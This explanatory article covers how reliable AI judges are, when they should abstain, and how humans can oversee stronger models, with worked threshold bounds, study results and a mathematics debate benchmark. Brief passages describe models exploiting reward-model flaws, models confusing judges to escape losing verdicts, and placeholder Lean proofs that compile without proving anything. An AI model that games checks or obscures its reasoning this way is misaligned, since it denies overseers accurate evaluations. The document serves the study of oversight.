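The judges in Jung and colleagues' study predicted which of two texts most people would prefer. Two obvious measures of a model's confidence are the probability it assigns to its verdict and the confidence level it states when prompted. Both were much too high, even for GPT-4-turbo, the strongest judge in the study.

They replaced these scores with "simulated annotators". The judge gets the same comparison in five separate prompts. Each prompt also shows one real annotator's choices in five other comparisons, and the judge predicts what that annotator would choose in the new one. Suppose the five predicted probabilities of choosing text A are 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.70. Their average is 0.73, so the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.73.

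The table shows the results for GPT-4-turbo. The calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Ranking is the measure from the first section, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Confidence score | Gap, chatbot replies | Ranking, chatbot replies | Gap, summaries | Ranking, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
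| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts, random choices as examples | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, real annotators' choices | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

The third row checks whether imitating real people matters. Prompts with coin-toss choices produced most of the improvement in calibration and in ranking on chatbot replies, so much of the benefit seems to come from averaging over varied prompts. The method also helped weak judges such as Mistral-7B, a small open model, whose ranking on chatbot replies rose from 0.457, worse than guessing, to 0.632. This matters because a cheap judge is only useful at the start of a chain if its confidence scores can identify some of the items it should pass on.

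### Lowering the threshold until the bound reaches the target

The developer sets a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. Jung and colleagues used 500 comparisons with human labels to find the threshold. They started with a very strict one, such as 0.999, and counted how many comparisons the judge's confidence exceeded it on, and how many of those judgments disagreed with the human labels.

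The observed disagreement rate could be low by luck, so the method uses an upper bound instead. If the judge disagrees with people on *k* of the *n* examples above the threshold, the bound is the largest true rate *R* that satisfies:

P(*k* or fewer disagreements in *n* examples, if the true rate is *R*) ≥ 0.10

Suppose 200 examples score above a threshold of 0.90 and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. If the true rate were 8.8%, there would still be a 10% chance of seeing 12 or fewer disagreements. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller. The bound is therefore 8.8%, which is below the 10% allowed, so the developer can try a lower threshold. Here is the whole search with invented counts:

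| Threshold | Examples above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 10.4% |

The search stops at a threshold of 0.85, where the bound exceeds 10%, so the judge uses 0.90. Even with no disagreements, at least 22 examples are needed to bring the bound below 10%. In that case, the bound is the *R* at which (1 − *R*)ⁿ equals 0.10, where *n* is the number of examples.

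Because the search moves downwards and stops at the first failure, it can go wrong only if the first threshold that is truly too low happens to pass. The bound limits the chance of that to 10%. A developer who instead tried hundreds of thresholds and kept the lowest one that passed would have hundreds of chances to be misled by a count that looked good by luck.

With several judges, the method repeats the threshold search for each one, using only the labelled examples on which all the earlier judges abstained. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' separate rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The developer also divides the 10% chance of failure among the judges. With three judges, each gets 3.3%, which raises the bound for 12 disagreements in 200 from 8.8% to just under 10%.

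### What the first results showed

The judges in the 2024 tests were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, all now long superseded, but the results still show how the method behaves. Jung and colleagues ran it 1,000 times on summaries of Reddit posts, each time with a different random set of labelled examples. With a target of 90% agreement with people, the method gave a verdict in an average of 55.7% of cases and reached the target in 90.8% of runs, about what you would expect with a 10% chance of failure. The two cheaper judges gave more than half of the verdicts. GPT-4-turbo never reached the target when it had to judge every case.

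The safety margin reduced coverage only slightly. When the researchers used GPT-4-turbo alone and chose the lowest threshold at which the observed rate met the target, coverage was 57.7%, but only 47.5% of runs succeeded. This is because an observed rate just under the limit is about as likely to underestimate the true rate as to overestimate it. Assuming that the confidence scores were accurate worked even less well. On comparisons from the Arena website, with a target of 85%, GPT-4-turbo with a threshold of 0.85 judged 95.2% of items but met the target in only 0.1% of runs. The full method judged 63.2% of items and met the target in 91.0% of runs.

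Those Arena results allow a rough estimate of abstention recall. GPT-4-turbo alone, with the same five prompts, disagreed with people on 215 of every 1,000 comparisons. The chain of judges gave verdicts on 632 and disagreed with people on about 90. It therefore avoided about 125 of the 215 errors, a recall of 58%. Abstaining on the same number of comparisons at random would have given 37%. GPT-4-turbo would have agreed with people on about two-thirds of the comparisons where the chain abstained. The estimate is rough because the cheaper judges, which gave most of the verdicts, don't make exactly the same errors as GPT-4-turbo.

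Jung and colleagues also checked whether the judges abstained where people disagree. They collected three to five new human judgements for each of 600 Arena comparisons and measured the share of people who sided with the majority. The average was 0.815 for comparisons on which the judges abstained and 0.902 for those they judged. If every comparison had exactly three annotators, people would have been unanimous on about 45% of the first group and 71% of the second. So the judges tended to abstain on more contested comparisons, but they also abstained on many that people found clear. The confidence score doesn't show whether the judge lacked some skill or the choice was a matter of taste.

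Using five prompts is also expensive. On the Arena data, the chain cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every item. With one prompt per judge, the chain cost about a third less than that baseline, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

### Searching the web before abstaining

A judge that is unsure because it doesn't know a fact may be able to look the fact up instead of passing the item to a stronger judge. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad tested this on factual questions in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (August 2026). The judge first marks an answer as true or false from memory. If it is too uncertain, it receives the top three web search results for the question and marks the answer again. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. Each stage has its own threshold, which the researchers fitted on labelled examples with the same kind of bound.

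They used 2,000 questions from each of four public question sets, half for fitting the thresholds and half for testing, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The table shows average coverage, with selective risk in brackets, when Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, judged answers from the smaller Qwen3-8B.

| Question set | At most 5% errors | At most 10% errors | At most 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
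| TriviaQA | 21% (4%) | 78% (9%) | 100% (14%) |
| PopQA | 19% (2%) | 89% (9%) | 100% (12%) |
| HotpotQA | 2% (2%) | 26% (8%) | 86% (18%) |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 5% (5%) | 81% (18%) |

Web search accounted for much of this coverage. With a 20% limit, it raised one judge's coverage on Natural Questions from 7% to 82%, and another's on HotpotQA from 40% to 85%. The gains came largely from better verdicts. The first judge judged 54% of all answers correctly from memory and 79% with search results, so it had far fewer errors to avoid by abstaining. But search made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of items.

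The judge gave almost no verdicts on the harder question sets when the limits were strict. A developer who needs 95% accuracy on Natural Questions would get none. Coverage also usually fell when the answers came from a stronger model. For answers by Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the judge, coverage at the 20% limit was 51% on Natural Questions and 53% on HotpotQA. In both cases the developer could tell from the abstentions that the judge was not good enough, which forced verdicts would have hidden.

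The theoretical guarantee is weaker here than in the 2024 method. Badshah and colleagues proved that the bound holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but their main procedure tries many pairs and keeps the one with the highest coverage. A pair could therefore pass by luck, a problem Jung and colleagues avoided by searching in order. Badshah and colleagues also offer a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs. In their tests of the main version, average selective risk stayed within the limit for every combination of judge, answering model and question set, though individual runs may have exceeded it.

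### What the guarantee promises

Both methods rely on new items resembling the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by fitting thresholds on comparisons between some chatbots and applying them to comparisons between others. With an 85% target, the method still succeeded in 91.0% of runs, although coverage fell to 55.4%. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches for two question sets three months later. Fewer than half of the pages were the same, but selective risk stayed within the limits. These results are reassuring about gradual change, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of task, because the new items in both tests came from the same source as the old ones.

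Badshah and colleagues state that any change in the task, the judge or the model being judged requires new thresholds. This is a problem if the judge's verdicts are used for training, because the model being judged then changes constantly. Training also pushes the model towards whatever the judge accepts, just as it pushed the agents in the robot experiments to exploit flaws in their reward model. Labelled examples from the start of training could therefore be misleading by the end.

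Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all accepted items. Suppose the judge is right on 98% of easy items, which make up 80% of those accepted, and on 58% of long technical arguments, which make up the other 20%. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so it meets a 90% target, yet its confident verdicts on technical arguments are little better than guesses. To detect this, the developer would have to label enough technical arguments to calculate a separate bound for them.

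The promise also covers only agreement with human annotators, so a judge can meet the target while repeating their mistakes. In one Arena comparison from the 2024 paper, the prompt is a question about who "Nicola Tesla" is. One reply is "A great electrical engineer". The other is longer but refers to Tesla as "she" and credits Tesla with being the first person to transmit information by radio. All the annotators preferred the longer reply, and so did Mistral-7B, confidently enough to give a verdict. The longer reply may well be more useful to some readers, but the method counts the agreement as a success either way.

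For the factual questions, another language model decided whether each answer matched a reference answer. With a 15% limit on errors, Qwen3-14B's coverage on Natural Questions was 56% under this rule and 0% when the researchers required an exact match in wording. The bound held under both rules because it limits only what the chosen rule defines as errors. A developer can't fit a threshold on items for which nobody has a trustworthy label or reference answer.

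### Asking the judge how sure it is

Asking a judge to state its confidence costs almost nothing, unlike collecting labelled examples. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) asked three models to mark psychology assignments from three British universities out of 100 and to rate their confidence on the same scale. They checked the ratings on 153 assignments, which each model marked under 27 different prompts. The last column of the table shows the average distance from the human mark on a separate set of 608 assignments.

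| Judge | Average confidence | Most common value | Correlation between confidence and error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 62 (56% of ratings) | 0.00 | 7.4 marks |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 78 (39%) | 0.11 | 7.2 marks |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9 | 85 (47%) | 0.05 | 7.2 marks |

A useful confidence score would correlate negatively with error. These correlations are zero or slightly positive, and each model gave nearly the same confidence rating whatever the assignment. Differences in confidence between models don't indicate accuracy either, since Gemini was far more confident than Claude but about equally accurate. A cut-off of 70 would have rejected most of Claude's marks and accepted all of Gemini's.

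Some of the "error" comes from the human marks, which are unreliable. In earlier studies of British degree marking that Corsi and colleagues cite, the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. No judge could foresee that noise, so even a good confidence score would correlate only weakly with error. But the noise can't explain why the ratings barely varied.

Asking the same judge to mark the work again wouldn't have revealed the errors either. When the models marked each of 165 assignments five times, Gemini gave the same degree class every time for 99.4% of them. All three models also overmarked weak assignments and undermarked strong ones, so averaging their marks didn't correct this.

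Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found a similar pattern in a small study. Six models had to match three short student texts to their authors' ages and genders. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time and averaged 88% confidence, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and averaged 67% confidence. In five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. The study can't show how common this is, because it used only three texts, all chosen because the youngest author wrote most formally.

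Stated confidence does better on multiple-choice exams. In an October 2026 study, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues asked models for an answer and the probability that it was correct, using 8,000 difficult text questions and 1,000 questions with images. More confident answers were generally more accurate, but most models were overconfident. On the image questions, average confidence exceeded accuracy for all eight models, by 10 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by almost 60 for the worst model.

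These figures concern the models' confidence in their own answers and may not carry over to judging. Choi and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers, with no option to abstain. On the image questions, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers but also 40% of wrong ones. A judge can accept many wrong answers and still have high overall accuracy if most of the answers it sees are correct. On the text questions, Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but accepting every answer would have scored 80.5%, because GPT-5.5 had answered that share of the questions correctly.

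The marking study and the exam study may have found different results because their tasks differ. An exam question has one right option, so a model that can't find a clear route to it has some evidence that it is struggling. Marking an essay always produces a plausible number, so the model may not get that evidence. Nobody has tested this explanation with the same models on both tasks.

### Offering "none of these"

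A developer can also add an option for cases in which no verdict fits, instead of asking for a number. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this in law. American courts often cite an earlier case with a short note of its holding, the point of law it decided. Each of the 5,314 test items showed five possible holdings and a passage with the note removed. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and gave the models a sixth option, that none of the holdings was right. "None" is strictly a verdict, because it is either true or false, but it works as an abstention for a lawyer, who then knows to look further.

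Six ordinary language models that return text chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the items that had no right one. In a pilot on 1,000 items, Demir also asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna for its confidence. The model chose a holding in 60% of the items with no right answer, and its confidence in those choices averaged 0.91, so a lawyer reading the output would have had no warning that they were wrong.

The test may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Most of the models were inexpensive, and those with adjustable reasoning ran at the lowest setting above none. The replacement holdings were also chosen for their similar wording, whereas in practice, when the authority is missing, the remaining options may all be obviously irrelevant.

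Demir also tested four "decision models", a new type of model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious was Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026. It chose a wrong holding in 30% of the items that had no right one, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the ordinary models. However, Jev also answered "none" in 26% of the items that did have a right holding, compared with 4% for Gemini, so it abstained more often but was no better at identifying when no holding was right.

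Models can neglect or overuse such an option. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models problems about ranked preferences, and some of the problems had no valid solution. When the models only had to pick a valid solution from a list, they seldom chose "none of the above", even if every listed solution was invalid. In another test, the models had to use an incomplete ranking to say whether someone preferred one item to another. An option for "not enough information" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise unanswerable questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it for questions that had an answer.

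Hosseini and colleagues also found one reason why models don't abstain. They gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer, in cases where the ranking doesn't determine the answer. All four almost always chose the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, even when it held 1 item and the other held 20, and they rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. A model that makes such an assumption has a definite answer and no apparent reason to choose "not enough information".

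A second judge can catch some of the errors that the first doesn't flag. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider, a decision model from Perplexity, chose the same option. This cut wrong holdings by about half, from 18.4% of all items to 9.4%. In the remaining errors, both models chose the same wrong holding. The share of correct answers barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.0%, but the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

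### Why a fitted threshold can work when stated confidence is wrong

A threshold fitted on labelled examples doesn't depend on the judge's stated confidence matching its accuracy. Suppose a judge gives 600 verdicts at 95% confidence and 400 at 85%, and is right on 92% of the first group and 60% of the second. A developer who wants 85% accuracy and takes the stated confidence at face value will accept every verdict, and only 79% will be right. With labels, the developer can set the threshold between the two groups. Accepting only the first group gives 92% accuracy at 60% coverage, even though the judge is overconfident in both.

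In the legal pilot, GPT-6 Luna's confidence was much too high, but treating every answer below 0.90 as an abstention reduced its wrong choices to about the level Demir achieved by using a decision model as a check. Nobody could have known without labelled items that 0.90 was a sensible cut-off.

When pplx-decider picked its most probable option, it chose a wrong holding in 56.5% of the items that had no right one, which is worse than Jev or Gemini. But its probability for "none" separated the two kinds of item better than Jev's did, with a ranking score of 0.89 against 0.78, and the default rule of picking the most probable option didn't use all of that information. When Demir lowered the probability at which pplx-decider's answer counted as "none", it recognised 58% of the items with no right holding instead of 43.5%, and wrongly answered "none" on 4.2% of the others instead of 1.8%.

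Fitting a threshold can't separate good verdicts from bad ones if a judge gives almost the same confidence to every item, as in the marking study. With a demanding target, the bound will then fail at every threshold, or pass only where a handful of items remain. Mistral-7B came close to this on the Arena data, where a threshold fitted to an 85% target left it with 0.0% coverage. Coverage that low shows the developer that the judge is useless for the purpose.

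With better confidence scores, a judge can decide a larger share of cases (its coverage) under the same guaranteed limit on errors. Badshah and colleagues used labelled examples to train an add-on that predicts whether one judge's verdicts are correct. Replacing the ordinary uncertainty score with these predictions raised coverage on HotpotQA from 4% to 44% under the same limit.

Miscalibrated confidence can also help people decide which outputs to check. Choi and colleagues sorted a model's answers into groups by stated confidence, simulated human checks on a random sample from each group, and weighted the results by group size. When they split 200 checks of GPT-5.5's exam answers in proportion to group size, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points. Checking 200 answers at random would give an error of about 2.8 points, so using the confidence ratings reduced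 the number of human labels needed for the same precision by roughly a fifth. Checking equal numbers from each group gave an error of 4.6 points, worse than ignoring confidence, because most answers fell into one large group that then received too few checks.

Labels from one task can't show whether a confidence threshold will work on another. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested Jev on 18 tasks, such as identifying emotions or persuasion strategies. On a typical task, Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 38% of items, and 82% of those answers were right. Passing the less confident items to a larger language model matched or beat using the larger model alone, for a quarter to half of the cost. But when rating empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev's confident answers were right only 38% of the time, about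 the same as always giving the most common answer.

All the larger language models also did badly on the empathy task, but an older, much smaller model trained on labelled examples had done well. This suggests that the human coders applied a consistent definition of empathy that the untrained models didn't share. Jev may have applied its own definition without difficulty, and so had no internal sign of a problem. A small labelled sample would have exposed it. Among 20 of Jev's confident answers, a researcher would expect to find about 12 errors. If the answers were 90% accurate, the chance of finding that many would be less than one in a million.

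## Mathematics answers that human judges cannot fully check

Fitting a confidence threshold for an AI judge requires items that people have already judged, but people may be unable to judge answers to the hardest mathematics problems. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed for this situation. It builds on the observation that someone who can't verify a 50-page proof can often check whether a particular step is wrong.

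### Judging one alleged error at a time

The benchmark has no answer key. One model writes a question and its answer, and every other model can look for faults in either. One confirmed fault removes the question. Otherwise, the other models answer it, and the model that wrote it either accepts each answer or alleges a specific fault. The two models can debate the allegation for up to five turns each, and then a panel of the other models votes on it. A unanimous vote settles the dispute, but if the panel is split, a person can uphold the allegation, reject it or leave it unresolved.

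In one dispute, the answer gave a correct formula for one measure of an operator's size but labelled it as a different measure. A judge can check this just by comparing two definitions. The answering model admitted the mistake, but GPT-3.5 still voted in its favour while writing that the criticism was valid. This split the vote, so the dispute went to a person.

Although a confirmed error proves that an answer is wrong, an answer with no confirmed errors may still contain one that the critic missed. Marro and colleagues therefore call such answers "critique-resilient" instead of correct. The method also depends on errors being easy to confirm once someone points them out. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, notes that some checks on mathematical work take little effort and are limited, while others need nearly as much skill as doing the work.

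### Obscure answers lose, but unresolved disputes don't count

A critic can allege that an answer is wrong, that the question itself is flawed, or that the answer is too obscure to check. A critic who alleges obscurity has to identify the gap, such as an undefined symbol, a major claim with no justification, or a computation too long to check in the time available. If the judges agree, the answer's author loses, as it would for a wrong answer. Under the judges' instructions, the critic wins even if the author supplies the missing justification during the debate.

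Adjudicators can answer "unknown" if the debate isn't clear enough, or if both sides make valid points that don't address each other. Marro and colleagues leave these unresolved disputes out of the ranking, to be analysed separately.

The obscurity rule encourages answers that people can check. Without it, a model with a doubtful proof could make the argument so long or vague that no critic could find an error. But the rule also means a correct answer can lose because the checker lacks the time or skill. The ranking therefore measures a mix of mathematical ability and clear explanation, and clear explanation matters more when the checkers are weaker.

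Dropping unresolved disputes avoids guessing at a winner, but it can reward confusing the judge. If a model would probably lose a dispute that the judge understood, it will rank higher by confusing the judge enough to get an "unknown", because a dropped dispute doesn't lower its score as a loss would. A critic who has made a false allegation has the same incentive. No rule discourages confusing debates the way the obscurity rule discourages confusing answers.

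Leaving out unresolved disputes, like deleting other abstentions, could bias the results. Researchers could test this by counting every unresolved dispute first as a win for one side and then as a win for the other, as with the bounds on firearms examiners' error rates.

### Results with eight models

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, which are all now superseded. Each model had up to five attempts to write a valid question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. Of the 352 questions planned, 271 survived the first stage. The four strongest models produced a valid question in every area, while GPT-3.5 managed only 8. Seven models attempted each surviving question, which gave 1,897 results:

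| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| The model failed to answer | 78 |
| The question's author accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The question's author alleged a fault | 618 |
| – the panel unanimously upheld the allegation | 566 |
| – the panel unanimously rejected it | 10 |
| – the dispute went to people | 44 |

(The last three rows add up to 620 instead of 618, so the published counts contain a small error.)

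The paper doesn't report how many disputes people left unresolved, but the number was probably zero. The ranking used 671 wins for question authors and 1,226 for answerers, which account for all 1,897 results. Subtracting the results that didn't involve people suggests that people upheld about 27 allegations and rejected about 15.

All the adjudicators had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, and they could use any tool, including language models. They could skip questions outside their competence, and a second person reviewed low-confidence verdicts. Including preliminary tests, they judged 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per claim.

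The first stage also removed many of the questions whose answers human judges might have been unable to check. A question was kept only if its author's own answer withstood every criticism, including criticism for obscurity. If nobody could check that answer within the budget, the question was likely to be dropped before any other model attempted it. The experiment therefore shows that people can settle disputes about questions with checkable answers, but it provides little evidence about questions whose answers people can't check.

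The rankings were stable. Scores fitted on four-fifths of the questions correctly predicted 92.2% of the results on the rest, compared with 64.6% for always predicting the more common result. The rankings also agreed fairly well with results on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement). Part of this stability comes from the large differences in ability between the models, since models close in ability are much harder to rank. According to GPT-5.4, a stronger model that the researchers used as a reference, GPT-3.5 answered 16% of questions correctly and the top four models answered 97% to 99% correctly.

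Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. The new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.98 or higher, even when GPT-3.5 was the adjudicator. On the project's website, they suggest that if GPT-3.5 can correctly benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models. But people had decided only about 2% of the results, so changing their verdicts could hardly have changed the ranking. And because nearly all the allegations were valid, a judge who upheld every one without reading it would have matched the final outcome in 96% of disputes.

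Another test has the same weakness. GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of GPT-3.5's verdicts on critiques, although GPT-3.5 could answer few of the questions itself. The F1 score for those verdicts was 0.976. A model that alleged an error every time would get the same score if 95.3% of the cases contained one. The test therefore doesn't show whether a weak judge can recognise a persuasive but false allegation, which a person overseeing a stronger model would need to do.

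No judge examined the 1,201 answers that the question's author accepted, either, and that is where undetected errors would be. To look for them, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question. It found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was at least 14.5% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't detect an error that both models made.

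### Experts who can only rule out an answer

People can also provide useful information without judging any part of a model's reasoning. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that span several specialities. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. On a multiple-choice question, this rules out one option. With enough such answers, researchers can estimate a model's accuracy without an answer key.

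For each question, the organiser picks one option at random and asks the specialist in that field whether it is correct. A "yes" gives the right answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong option. Because the choice is random, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

Let *K* be the number of options and *A* the model's accuracy. Among the questions where the specialist said "no", let *q* be the share on which the model chose the ruled-out option. A model that is right never chooses that option. A model that is wrong has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that same option is 1/(*K* − 1). Therefore:

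*q* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1), which gives *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*

With four options and a model that chooses the ruled-out option 10% of the time, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%.

Ruling out an option provides less information than giving the right answer, so the estimate needs more labels. Yin and colleagues show that it takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many to reach the same precision. That is about 3.9 times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

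The researchers tested the method with GPT-5-nano, a small model. The table shows the average of three runs, with the typical standard error after the ± sign. The second and third columns each use 120 labels for GPQA and 300 for the others. The last column combines the ordinary labels with a larger number of ruled-out options and gives more weight to the more precise estimate.

| Test | Full answer key | Right answers only | Ruled-out options only | Combined |
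|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |

The method did badly when there were many options and the model was often wrong. When the task was to assign Japanese financial reports to 16 industries, the estimate from ruled-out options alone was 10.8%, with a standard error of 16.5 points. Yin and colleagues also used ruled-out options to guide an automated search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

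However, the researchers created the ruled-out options from known answers, so these experiments test the statistical method but not how often real specialists make mistakes. Suppose a model answers questions with four options, choosing the correct option 70% of the time and each wrong option 10% of the time. If 5% of the specialists' "no" answers reject the correct option, the model will choose a rejected option in 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 70% = 13% of cases, and the formula will give an accuracy of only 61%.

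The option to rule out must also be chosen at random. Experts who chose it themselves would probably pick the most obviously wrong one. If the model chose that option only 2% of the time, the formula would give an accuracy of 94% instead of 70%.

The specialist's "no" on this yes/no form is a verdict, not an abstention, and a cardiologist who can't tell whether the patient has heart disease has no way to say so. Yin and colleagues suggest treating uncertain answers as noise. That may work if the errors are random, but deleting the uncertain cases would probably make the model look more accurate than it is. Even a perfect estimate of average accuracy doesn't show which of the model's answers are wrong.

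### How mathematicians check proofs they can't fully follow

Problems in research mathematics rarely come with a list of possible answers to rule out, and AI now produces proofs much faster than people can read them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science.

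Some mathematicians publish AI-written proofs with a statement of what people haven't yet checked. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (2026) presents a proof developed with AI agents and audited by other AI systems. It calls itself a preliminary report and says that no person has yet independently worked through every long argument line by line. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which covers a collection of OpenAI's results, identifies no confirmed substantive error that remains uncorrected. But it leaves open the possibility of gaps in the proofs and says that people haven't reconstructed all of them. In the benchmark's terms, these proofs have survived criticism, but parts of them remain unresolved.

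Experts can also check specific errors that AI tools find. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checking tool that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, but experts confirmed them, and the preprints' main conclusions held after revision. The same approach works on human proofs. According to Torres, when a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

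A failure to find errors is much weaker evidence. In another case described in the *Notes*, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof and OSVerify found a major error in it. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and AI systems reviewed it three more times and found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the proof.

Mathematicians also debate who should do the work of clarifying an obscure argument. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) argues that referees shouldn't have to clean up unclear AI-generated arguments, and that authors should make them easy to check. This is close to the benchmark's obscurity rule, except that a referee can usually ask for a clearer version, while a model in the benchmark loses without a chance to clarify.

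### What a machine-checked proof settles

When someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so mathematicians don't have to. People can then trust the proof without following it or trusting whoever wrote it.

The largest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a readable paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would be about 60,000 pages long. A day after the release, the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*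 (2026). They confirmed four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves that exact statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Lean code can compile without proving anything, because Lean has a placeholder that tells it to assume a result. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an audit of one model's results on one benchmark rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs for this reason. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ruled this out for the Riemann proof. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

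The kernel itself could also contain a bug. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who works on Lean, describes a short spike in bugs found in the kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Using several checkers helps because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and that checker has itself been formally verified.

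The kernel can't determine whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, a theorem may be meant to cover every fluid flow that meets certain conditions, but if the conditions in the formal version contradict each other, no flow can meet them. The statement is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement was already in Mathlib and experts had carefully vetted it.

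Most new results need definitions that the community hasn't vetted. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel (2026) examined a set of AI-generated proofs from August 2026. The machine-checked proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, and the statements that people still had to check took up 55.6 kilobytes. This greatly reduces human work, but the statements introduced 218 new definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change what a theorem means.

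A formal proof may also differ from the written proof published with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that this happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. The Lean check establishes only the formal theorem, so anyone relying on the written argument has to check it separately.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that certainty isn't enough, and that a proof must also be intelligible to people and give them insight. They dispute what should count as a proof, and don't cast doubt on the theorem. But their point matters for oversight, because a mathematician who trusts the result without understanding it may be no better able to judge the next AI-written argument that comes without a formal proof.

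### Checking that the statement is the intended one

Comparing a formal statement with the original is a much smaller task than checking a proof, but people and AI systems still make mistakes. *EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean library for economics and computation, displays each paper's statement next to its formal version so that a person can compare them. It also shows an AI translation of the formal version back into ordinary mathematics, made without access to the paper. *EconCSLib* reports that errors and imprecision at this step are the most common problems found, such as a formal statement that assumes something the paper proves.

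For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers asked an AI system to compare each formal statement with the original paper and to look for a simpler proof or a disproof. If a theorem that took experts many pages to prove has a two-line formal proof, the formal statement is probably a mistranslation. As in the benchmark, a person can check this evidence without understanding the original proof.

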